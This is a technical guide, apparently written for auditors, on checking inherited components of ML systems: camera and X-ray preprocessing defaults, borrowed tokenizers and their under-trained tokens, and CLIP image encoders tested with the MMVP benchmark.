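Several experiments show that conventional image processing, though designed for people, also helps models. Hansen and colleagues had no large labeled collection of raw images, so they simulated one by reversing the usual processing steps on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They compared image classifiers trained on the simulated raw images with classifiers trained on the same images after full processing. For MobileNets, a family of small models, processing raised accuracy by 7.0 percent on average. Tone mapping alone accounted for a 5.8 percent gain, and noise removal for less than 0.3 percent.

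Processing helped larger models less. It raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 67.5 to 71.0 percent, and of the even larger ResNet-101 from 70.1 to 72.3 percent. Processing also made models transfer better between two sensors, presumably because it made the sensors' images more alike. A team that switches to raw input may therefore get a model that works less well with other cameras.

Gamrian and colleagues trained detectors from scratch on seven datasets of real raw images. Standard processing beat raw input on six, and the two nearly tied on the seventh. The gap was largest on night driving scenes with a very wide range of brightness, where raw input scored 30.4 and standard processing scored 38.9. Most values in raw images like these are close to zero, which makes edges and patterns hard for a model to learn.

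Their own system did better than both, with 44.5 on the same scenes. It replaces the camera's processing with a small module that applies gamma, brightness, color correction and white balance side by side, then combines the results. The module learns its settings together with the detector, and the only aim is accurate detection. In a further test with a different detector, the researchers added artificial weather to the night scenes and trained separate models for each condition:

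| Condition | Raw | Standard processing | Task-tuned module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49.6 | 51.0 | 56.6 |
| Rain | 43.0 | 45.1 | 53.1 |
| Snow | 39.7 | 37.4 | 53.2 |
| Fog | 42.9 | 41.0 | 54.1 |

Standard processing performed better than raw input in clear weather and rain but worse in snow and fog, a difference that a single average would not have shown.

Retraining a detector is not always possible, and the default can do more harm when the detector stays fixed. *POS-ISP* (Won, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a detector trained on ordinary photographs and left it unchanged. On dark scenes, the detector scored 37.6 with the camera's own JPEG files, 44.1 with minimally processed raw images, and 47.8 with processing tuned for detection. It did worst on the JPEG files, even though they most resemble its training data. The comparison doesn't show which step lowered the score, because the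 JPEG files reflect all of the camera's processing, including compression.

Studies disagree about raw input partly because they define "raw" differently. Vijayakumar and colleagues used unprocessed sensor data, whereas the "raw" images in *POS-ISP* had already been demosaiced and corrected for faulty pixels. "Standard processing" also varies, from a camera's built-in settings to an open-source program. An auditor who reads that raw input is better or worse should check which steps the researchers removed.

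The gain from tuning also depends on the light. At CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, Chen and colleagues presented a processor with only about 3,000 adjustable numbers, trained together with the detector. Average precision rose from 58.4 with default processing to 63.9 on a low-light dataset, but only from 88.3 to 89.9 on daylight pictures. Demosaicing alone gave 58.5 in low light and 87.7 in daylight, so the default steps after it added little in either case. A daytime application may have little reason to replace those steps.

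Tuned processing can itself become an unsuitable default. When Won and colleagues tried the *ReconfigISP* method with another detector on a mixture of dark and well-lit pictures, it scored 14.0, compared with 44.3 for minimally processed images. The tuning had favored the dark pictures, and the resulting fixed settings overexposed the others. Won and colleagues' own method adjusts its settings to each picture, but detection was still worse than with minimal processing on 12 percent of the pictures in that mixture. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) also provides evidence that different scenes need different processing. For example, pictures containing electric lights or direct sun did best with tone mapping.

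### Film calibrated on light skin

Reference images can also carry defaults, and color film is the best-known case. Kodak supplied many photo labs with printers and, from the 1950s, a reference card for calibrating them. 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards* describes the original as a set of color swatches with a picture of Shirley Page, a white Kodak employee. Technicians made test prints and adjusted the printer until the colors looked right. According to Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin*, the women on later cards were also light-skinned and called "Shirley", and television and film had their own light-skinned color standards for decades.

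A lab could match the card perfectly and still print darker faces badly, because the check, like the supplier's tests for Ariane 5, covered only the original case. Roth (2009), in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, traces the poor rendering of darker skin to a bias toward light skin in the film itself and in the design of digital cameras, which photographers and manufacturers later had to correct.

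If a camera or film loses detail in darker faces, a model trained on the pictures can't learn that detail, no matter how many pictures the team collects. Roth's history of photography gives auditors a reason to ask which faces, scenes or charts a camera maker used to tune its cameras, though it doesn't estimate how much this loss affects any current model.

### Chest X-rays and racial disparities

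Medical images go through a similar chain. An X-ray detector often records 12 bits per point, or 4,096 shades of gray, more than a radiologist can distinguish. Radiologists therefore use windowing, which stretches a chosen range of grays across the screen's full brightness range, and they change the window to suit what they are looking for. *WindowNet* (2023) notes that the publishers of Chest X-ray 14, a widely used dataset, reduced its images to 8 bits, or 256 shades, before release. An evenly spaced reduction merges every 16 shades into one. In the *WindowNet* experiments, both greater bit depth and a suitable window improved classification.

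The direction of the X-ray beam also matters. For patients who can stand, the beam usually passes from back to front. For those who can't, staff often use a mobile machine and send it from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the view therefore indicates how sick a patient is, and that a model could use it as a shortcut instead of looking for disease. Yayan (2026) likewise cautions in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* that differences between views may reflect both technique and severity of illness.

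Models can also identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) largely ruled out body-mass index as the explanation, because a model using only body-mass index had an AUROC of 0.55. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

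This ability is a concern because of underdiagnosis, where a model labels a sick patient healthy and the patient goes untreated. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) drew attention to the problem. According to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), the 2021 paper found more underdiagnosis among Black patients, but such differences tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Sutariya and Petersen also cite Lotter (2024), who found that technical settings such as the view contribute a great deal to a model's ability to recognize race, and that correcting for them reduced the disparity in underdiagnosis.

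Sutariya and Petersen then tested whether simple preparation steps would help. They trained diagnostic models on frontal X-rays from one hospital's dataset and tested them on that dataset and on 51,627 images from another. They compared ordinary preparation with three alternatives: blacking out everything except the area around the lungs, cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, and boosting local contrast. To measure how much information about race each model retained, they froze the model and trained a small extra part to predict race. They repeated everything five times.

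| Preparation | Race prediction, second hospital | Diagnosis, second hospital | Racial gap in diagnosis, second hospital | Racial gap in diagnosis, first hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 | 0.033 |
| Blacking out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

All figures are AUROC values or average differences between them. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, but their evidence for it is mixed. At the second hospital, cropping made race harder to predict with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. At the first, it didn't make race harder to predict, and the gap in diagnostic performance grew slightly. Boosting contrast left race just as easy to predict but narrowed the gap at both hospitals. The gaps are reported without error margins, so some of these differences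 may be due to chance. An auditor who wants to reduce disparities in diagnosis should measure them directly, because a model that retains less information about race is not necessarily fairer.

### Running the check

The auditor starts by recovering the settings. For a camera, she asks the manufacturer for the firmware version, the processing settings and some raw files. Medical images usually come in DICOM format, which stores technical details with the picture, although these may be hard to find. For *PadChest* (2019), a large X-ray dataset, the view had to be collected from several fields, some of them free text. If someone has converted the files, the auditor should compare a random sample with the originals, as *Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography* (2026) did. She should also run one original image through both the training code and the product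 code and subtract one result from the other. Any difference means that the product prepares images differently from the way they were prepared for training.

She then varies one setting at a time and keeps the pictures, labels and detector the same. For each setting, she should test the current default, the extremes the product could meet and, where possible, the step switched off. She also needs to know how much scores vary by chance. In *POS-ISP*, three training runs of the same method typically differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so a gain of 0.2 from a single run means little. Because the stages affect one another, she also needs to test the final combination of settings.

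It's best to test each setting with the existing model and again after retraining. If accuracy drops at first but recovers with retraining, the model had adapted to the old setting, and the team must retrain if it changes that setting. If the loss remains, as it did for YOLOv8m and saturation, the new setting probably removes something the model needs. Retraining for every value takes a lot of compute, so the auditor can use the existing model to choose which settings to study further. The auditor should still retrain at least once with minimal processing, because the existing model may have adapted to the default. If the product will run on many cameras, the team can also train on pictures with varied processor settings, which Molloy and colleagues found made detectors more robust.

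The results should appear separately for each relevant condition, such as night, snow, distance, camera model or X-ray view, and for each group of people the system affects. For diagnosis, they should include error rates at the threshold the product uses. AUROC alone can miss a disparity, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. If a model's scores are uniformly higher for one group, the ranking within that group stays the same, but more of its healthy members cross the threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 299 chest X-ray models, none of which had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either of two hospitals. At a shared threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly by race for 259 of the models at one hospital and 140 at the other.

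## Checking a borrowed tokenizer

A language model receives text only as tokens, so it depends on the tokenizer that produces them. Developers often reuse the tokenizer from an earlier model. GPT-3, OPT and RoBERTa, for example, all use GPT-2's. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) list several such cases, note that developers rarely document their reasons, and suspect that the cost of designing and testing a new tokenizer explains many of these decisions.

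### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method from data compression. BPE starts with single bytes or characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It then counts again and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

Suppose the sample contains "cat" five times, "bat" four times and "car" three times. The first three merges are:

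| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | How the words now split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + t | 9 | at | c-at, b-at, c-a-r |
| 2 | c + at | 5 | cat | cat, b-at, c-a-r |
| 3 | b + at | 4 | bat | cat, bat, c-a-r |

The tokenizer saves these merges and applies them in the same order to any new text. It would split "rat" into "r" and "at", and "cart" into four single letters.

After the third merge, "at" no longer occurs on its own in the sample, because "cat" and "bat" have absorbed it. It stays in the vocabulary, but a model trained only on this sample would never learn to use it. Real vocabularies contain many such leftovers. GPT-2's includes "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username TheNitromeFan. Even a single file can add odd tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of coding models, to one document that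 repeated placeholder text to demonstrate long variable names in Java.

### What a team inherits with the tokenizer

A tokenizer also has rules that change or cut the text before merging begins. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how these rules differ among widely used tokenizers. The examples below come from Google's T5 and several other language models.

| Choice | How tokenizers differ | Possible problem in a new use |
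|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | T5's has no curly brackets; many others fall back on single bytes for missing characters | T5 models handle many programming languages poorly |
| Numbers | Llama 3.2 cuts digits into groups of three from the left; Qwen 3 uses single digits; BLOOM learns the splits from its sample | In Llama 3.2, "1337" splits into "133" and "7", which doesn't match the thousands |
| Whitespace | XGLM reduces tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to one space; GPT-2 keeps each as a separate token | XGLM loses the indentation in program code; GPT-2 needs many tokens for it |
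| Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character | XGLM converts special forms of a character to the ordinary one; GPT-2 changes nothing | In XGLM, "10²" becomes "102"; in GPT-2, two identical-looking versions of "é" get different tokens |

An auditor can see most of these effects in a few minutes. She encodes some real text from the new use, decodes it and compares the result with the original. The text should include whatever matters most in the product, such as dates, doses, program code or foreign names. If the decoded text differs, the tokenizer has lost information before the model could use it. She should also check how the tokenizer splits the text, since a number can decode correctly even if the model receives it in awkward pieces.

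The number of tokens per word is worth recording for each language. Altıntaş and colleagues found that TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer, averaged 7.7 tokens per Farsi word, while XGLM's multilingual tokenizer averaged 1.4. A product that cuts off input after 1,024 tokens would keep about 130 Farsi words with TokenMonster and about 750 with XGLM's tokenizer.

### Tokens the model never learned

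Researchers call a token under-trained if it was rare or absent in the model's training text, as some English tokens would be in the earlier example of the Spanish medical notes. Land and Bartolo searched for such tokens in 24 open models. For each model, they tested the 2 percent of the vocabulary that looked most suspicious. Two families of borrowed tokenizers allow a direct comparison:

| Tokenizer | Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
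|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 | 993 | 178 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built the tokenizer from the same text they used to train the model, and almost every token got enough training. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained on different text, and the number of under-trained tokens rose to 178. The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", another token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The tests confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2 itself.

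These models also differ in size and training, so the mismatch may not explain the whole increase. Two sizes of Google's Gemma share a tokenizer, yet the tests confirmed 3,161 of 5,117 tokens as under-trained in the smaller model and only 800 in the larger. Still, both borrowed tokenizers had more under-trained tokens in their new models. Land and Bartolo also found some of the highest counts in models that combined a large external tokenizer with new training data.

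### How to find them

The first of the procedure's three steps needs only the tokenizer. For every token in the vocabulary, the auditor decodes its number into text and encodes that text again. If she gets a different number, the token is unreachable, meaning that ordinary text can never produce it. She must skip tokens that contain only part of a character, because they don't decode into valid text.

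Unreachable tokens are mostly wasted space, but they often point to a configuration error. In Cohere's Command R models, the test found more than 1,400 manually added emoji that no input could trigger. In OLMo, it found over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, although the model had apparently seen many of them in training. A change in a newer version of the tokenizer software was partly responsible, so an auditor should record the software version along with the vocabulary file.

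A token that passes the round-trip test can also reveal an error. The makers of StableLM2 took over an OpenAI tokenizer and added a rule to split numbers into single digits, which should have made the old tokens for longer numbers unreachable. The model had never learned those tokens, but they still passed the test because one version of the tokenizer was misconfigured.

The second step uses the model's weights. A model has a list of learned numbers, or embedding, for each token. It uses input embeddings to read tokens and output embeddings to calculate which token is likely to come next. In many models these are separate. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The input embedding of a token that appears in the text also receives updates that counteract the shrinking, while that of an unused token drifts toward zero or stays near its small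 starting value. The indicator is therefore the length of the token's input embedding **e**:

|**e**| = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

The shorter the embedding, the more suspicious the token.

Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and these need a different indicator. Training adjusts every output embedding at every step, and it pushes tokens that are never the right answer in a similar direction. The auditor picks *k* tokens that she knows are unused and averages their embeddings to get a reference **u**. She then measures how far each token's embedding points away from it:

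**u** = (**e**₁ + **e**₂ + … + **e**ₖ) / k

distance = 1 − (**e** · **u**) / (|**e**| × |**u**|)

A distance near 0 means the token resembles the unused ones. If the reference were (−3, 4), the embedding (−6, 8) would have a distance of 0, and (4, 3) a distance of 1.

Many vocabularies contain placeholders that can serve as the unused tokens. A team training a new model can also add its own. *MUTANT* (2025), a project on tokenizers for several languages, added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data.

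The right indicator depends on how the model was trained. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo could not find its unused tokens by looking for short input embeddings and had to use the output embeddings instead. This is another reason to include training settings in the provenance record.

The third step is to prompt the model. The indicators only rank tokens, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2 percent and wrote repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1 percent or more. To see what they missed by testing only the top 2 percent, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo and found 191 under-trained ones. The top 2 percent had included more than nine in ten of these. The threshold is strict, so a token that barely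 reaches 1 percent can still cause errors.

If the weights are not available, an auditor can ask the model to repeat a token. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes testing a model by asking it to repeat a string "and nothing else". The DeepSeek models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

### What later models show

Some of these tokens have passed through several companies. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained " ForCanBeConverted", a fragment of program code. Alibaba, Meta and Stability AI built on that tokenizer for Qwen, Llama 3 and StableLM2. Land and Bartolo found the fragment or a longer version of it under-trained in all three. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a scan of model weights that found the longer version again in Qwen2.5.

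The new vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o had a different problem. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had experts examine its Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The experts classed 773 of them, or 47 percent, as unwanted, mostly phrases from gambling and pornography sites. OpenAI kept the vocabulary for later models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

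The researchers asked several models to repeat these tokens. GPT-4o correctly repeated 54 percent of them, compared with 96 percent of normal Chinese tokens. The later GPT-4.1 did no better, with 52 and 97 percent. GPT-4-turbo repeated all the phrases correctly. Its older vocabulary had no single tokens for them, so it processed each one as a series of shorter tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam was common in the first stage of training and missing from later stages. They did not test GPT-5.

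The most recent figures are much higher, but they come from broader tests. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models, which included Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, both from 2026, failed at least one task on 12 to 20 percent of tokens. These figures are not comparable with the 0.1 to 1 percent that Land and Bartolo typically found, because a model can miscount a token's letters but handle the token well otherwise.

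Many of the failures still cause errors in practical use. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. In a sample of failing tokens from five models, 71 percent also caused an error in at least one practical task, such as answering a question about a name, copying text or completing program code.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

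Altıntaş and colleagues tested how much the choice of tokenizer affects a whole model, which can't be learned from counting faulty tokens. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters, each with a different existing tokenizer. The models had the same architecture, data sources and number of training tokens, and any token that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embedding in each of those models.

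They then wrote simple questions that most of the models could answer, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers translated 40 of them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish and altered them in realistic ways, with typing errors, missing accents, text typed on a foreign keyboard or decorative letters. Further questions covered mathematics and science. The researchers measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost:

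loss = (accuracy on original text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on original text

A model that falls from 80 to 60 percent has therefore lost 25 percent. Average losses ranged from 17 to 27 percent. The table gives six of the fourteen results.

| Tokenizer | Main design | Accuracy on original text | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | English only | 76% | 17% |
| ByT5 | Single bytes | 80% | 22% |
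| XGLM | Multilingual | 86% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | English only | 84% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | Multilingual | 87% | 26% |
| Tekken | Multilingual | 85% | 27% |

The middle of this ranking is not very informative, because the Llama 3.2 version's average loss varied from 24 to 27 percent when the researchers trained it from three different random starting points. Some differences on particular kinds of text were far larger. Decorative Unicode letters reduced the models' accuracy by 53 percent on average but XGLM's by only 11 percent, because its tokenizer converts them to ordinary letters. The same rule turns "10²" into "102", so a default that helps with social media posts could corrupt the exponents in a physics textbook.

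A larger model didn't help much. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters both lost 26 percent, and one with 7 billion lost 22 percent. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 78 to 93 percent across these sizes. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or the amount of training.

The paper's tests of commercially developed models cast some doubt on the claim about training. The experimental model with the Qwen 3 tokenizer lost 26 percent, but Alibaba's released Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters lost 17 percent, and the version with 8 billion lost 11 percent. The released models had much more training, and on different data, so the comparison can't settle the question. But an auditor shouldn't assume that a weakness in a small experimental model will be as severe in a finished product.

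### When a mismatch does no obvious harm

The most robust tokenizer in the experiment, TokenMonster, was built only from English text. Four of the five test languages were outside its original purpose, so an auditor reading its record would have expected it to do badly. A mismatch between a component's original purpose and its new use is a reason to test the component, but it doesn't prove that the component causes harm.

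Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that consistency helped make TokenMonster robust. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster treats them alike, so small changes in the text change fewer tokens. Training on English text probably doesn't explain the robustness, because GPT-2's tokenizer is also English-only and finished in the lower half.

The result also looks less impressive in absolute terms. TokenMonster's model had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, so it had less to lose. Multiplying each model's original accuracy by the share it kept gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on altered text, which is about 63 percent for TokenMonster and between 62 and 67 percent for all fourteen models. The experiment's design may explain some of the low starting accuracy. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, and TokenMonster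 uses more tokens for the same text, so its model was trained on 216 gigabytes of text while XGLM's was trained on 477.

Other experiments showed clearer harm. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained models with 54 tokenizers on text in 31 languages. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Building the tokenizer from English text alone worsened average bits per byte more than any other single change they tried. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample made predictions worse in all 31 languages.

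Giving neglected languages more of the vocabulary didn't work either. When the researchers gave the languages with the least training text the largest shares of the tokenizer's sample, results worsened most for Tamil, which had received the largest share of all. They suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn all the extra tokens. This is much the same problem as in OLMo, so a better-matched vocabulary only helps if the model also gets enough text to learn it.

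How much a mismatch matters also depends on the task. Lotz and colleagues trained models on English text with six different tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer made little difference to English tasks but consistently affected translation, where a 350-million-parameter model with a multilingual tokenizer beat a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's tokenizer.

### Judging a tokenizer without training a model

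An auditor who could predict how well a model will perform by measuring its tokenizer alone would save a lot of money. Researchers have proposed many such measures, including tokens per word, how evenly the tokens are used, and how often the splits match meaningful parts of words.

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested whether 29 tokenizer measures predict the performance of 159 models on 48 benchmarks in nine languages, and found that none did so reliably. The strongest, the number of tokens that begin with a space, had a correlation of 0.27 with performance, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. Almost every measure correlated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others, and combining two measures barely improved the predictions.

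The choice of tokenizer did make a difference. Average performance varied by 4.5 percentage points among the fourteen *TokSuite* models, and scores on one benchmark ranged from 36 to 82 percent. But the measures did not predict which tokenizer would do well.

Meister and colleagues had more success. They took nine measures separately for each language and trained a simple statistical model to predict which of two tokenizers would lead to better text prediction. The model was right for 89 percent of pairs that included a tokenizer from a family it had not seen. This fell to 74 percent when each measure had a single overall value instead of one per language.

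These results can be reconciled. Meister and colleagues forecast how well a model predicts text, whereas Lopardo and colleagues looked at task performance, and a small gain in prediction may not improve a particular task. The successful forecasts also relied on dozens of models with the same architecture and training data to determine how much weight to give each measure. A team choosing among many tokenizers for a new multilingual model could use this method to narrow its options, but an auditor with one borrowed tokenizer and one finished model has no comparable set of models from which to learn the weights.

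She can therefore use the tokenizer alone to find definite faults and costs, but not to decide whether the model would perform better with another one. The checks differ in what they require:

| Check | What it requires | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode real text | Tokenizer | Lost symbols or spacing, awkward number splits |
| Round trip for every token | Tokenizer | Unreachable tokens and configuration errors |
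| Tokens per word in each language | Tokenizer | Higher costs and text cut off early |
| Count of each token in the training text | Tokenizer and training text | Tokens the model rarely or never saw |
| Embedding indicators | Model weights | Probable under-trained tokens |
| Prompts to repeat a token | Working model | Tokens the model cannot handle |
| Original and altered questions | Working model | Sensitivity to typing errors, accents or formatting |
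| Swap test | At least two newly trained models | Whether another tokenizer would work better |

The swap test takes by far the most computing, but using small models can reduce the amount. Training a 350-million-parameter model took Lotz and colleagues about 85 percent fewer hours of computing than training one with 2.7 billion. For translation, the small and large models ranked the tokenizers in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The agreement was only 0.33 for multiple-choice questions and about zero for summaries. A small swap test is therefore most useful when the product works in several languages. On English tasks, the differences between tokenizers were mostly too small for a small test to detect.

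### Repairing or replacing a tokenizer after training

If only some tokens are faulty, the team may not need a new tokenizer. The simplest fix to try is deleting the merges that create them, so that the text reaches the model as smaller tokens. Tang and colleagues tried this and repaired 37 percent of the failing tokens in a Llama model and 41 percent in Qwen3.8, but broke so many others that the total number of failures rose. In Qwen3.8, for example, "rastructure" was a faulty token, but the tokenizer also used it to build "Infrastructure", which had worked well.

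Their own method leaves the tokenizer alone and changes its output. For each faulty token, it searches in advance for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text and that the model handles correctly. The software then substitutes that sequence whenever the faulty token appears in an input. This repaired 85 percent of the faulty tokens on average and left all the others unchanged. Preparing the list of substitutions took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and using it slowed the models by less than 0.1 percent on average. The team has to prepare a new list after any further training. Some faulty tokens, including about 5 percent of those in Qwen3.8, can't be replaced because the vocabulary has no other way to spell them. The method also doesn't fix how the tokenizer splits numbers or help with a language that needs too many tokens.

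A more drastic option is to calculate the model's predictions byte by byte, which avoids the old token boundaries without retraining. When Altıntaş and colleagues tried an existing method for this on one of their models, its average accuracy loss on altered text fell from 26 to 17 percent. But the method would be impractical for most products, because accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 86 to 65 percent, and a test of 40 examples took several hours instead of a few minutes.

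Teams can also add tokens to an existing vocabulary and continue training, as Rakuten did to improve a model's Japanese. Land and Bartolo found that some of the added tokens were under-trained, including a fragment of Waseda University's name, so an auditor should repeat the search after any such addition.

If a team replaces the whole tokenizer, every token without a counterpart in the old vocabulary needs a new embedding, and the rest of the model has to adapt to text that is split differently. The embeddings can be a large part of a small model. In the *TokSuite* experiment, the choice of vocabulary alone made the total size vary from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. Embeddings usually make up a smaller share of larger models, but those models still need further training. The team then has to repeat any fine-tuning and testing that followed the original training. A reward model that shares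 the old vocabulary may need changes too.

The computing needed to replace a tokenizer depends on how much further training the model needs to recover its abilities. Training from scratch gives a rough upper limit. Each of the *TokSuite* models took three to five days on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the 2.7-billion-parameter models that Lotz and colleagues trained took between 1,650 and 2,120 processor hours each. Leading commercial models need far more. For a finished product, it therefore makes sense to correct configuration errors and replace faulty tokens first, and to leave replacing the whole tokenizer until the team trains its next base model.

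## Checking a pretrained encoder

An auditor can't decode an encoder's output and compare it with the original input, as they could with a tokenizer, and can't tell from the output's numbers which details are missing. The auditor has to work out which details the encoder's training did not require it to keep, and then test whether the output contains them.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, became the usual source of the image encoder in open models that answer questions about pictures. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web and the text that came with them. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). Contrastive training makes the vectors of an image and its caption more similar, and those of mismatched images and captions less similar.

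For a batch of images and captions, the training program calculates the similarity *s* between every image and every caption. The loss for image *i*, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

Here sᵢᵢ is the image's similarity to its own caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. The program does the same for each caption against all the images.

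Suppose a batch contains a photo of a dog, and the captions are "a dog in a garden", "a red car" and "a birthday cake". If the photo's similarities to them, already divided by τ, are 5, 2 and 1, the right caption gets 94 percent of the total and the loss is about 0.07. If the photo were mirrored so that the dog faced the other way, the same similarities would give the same loss, so nothing in this batch rewards the encoder for recording the dog's direction. Real batches contain thousands of captions, and a detail matters if a caption mentions it and a rival caption would otherwise fit. The encoder can therefore drop details that the captions don't mention, but the objective doesn't force it to.

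People leave a lot out when they caption images. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions, for words about position, number, negation and time. They then read samples to estimate how many captions actually described these things in the picture. The table shows their estimates alongside the scores of one of the largest LAION-trained CLIP models on multiple-choice tests of the same concepts.

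| Skill | Share of captions | CLIP's accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of", "under") | 0.1% | 26% | 25% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 60% | 11% |
| Negation ("not red") | 0.1% | 13% | 25% |
| Before or after an event | 0.2% | 59% | 50% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of the captions. CLIP did worse than chance on negation because it tends to ignore the word "not" and choose an attribute that the object has. The counting result may overstate CLIP's ability, since those test images came from LAION. Across 32 models of different sizes, more compute did not improve results on position or time.

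The gap seems to come from what people choose to say. When Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption 100 photographs under an older dataset's instructions, 2 captions contained a real negation, compared with 52 under instructions that asked for negation.

### How the encoder feeds a language model

CLIP's image encoder divides an image into square patches. The version in LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and uses patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. The encoder produces one vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. CLIP uses only the summary vector to match images with captions.

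LLaVA uses a small network called a connector to convert the 576 patch vectors into the form of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes them as extra tokens placed before the question. The developers first trained the connector alone, then the connector and the language model together. They kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout, so the effects of caption training on the encoder remained.

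### The MMVP test

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for the consequences. They needed pairs of images that look clearly different to a person but that CLIP encodes almost identically. To find them, they used a second encoder, DINOv2, which was trained on images without any text. They selected pairs whose cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

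The researchers examined such pairs by eye and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting test, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25 percent. People answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini beat guessing on pairs, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

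Tong and colleagues sorted the failures into nine types, including direction, counting and viewpoint, and built a second test for CLIP-style encoders with 15 pairs of each type. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two types. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both contain CLIP, tended to do poorly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations are only suggestive, because each is calculated from nine points, and each point from few pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single categories, because one pair changes a category's score by 6.67 points. It also shows that the old encoders are still weak on this test, with two OpenAI CLIP models scoring 12.6 and 17.8 percent overall.

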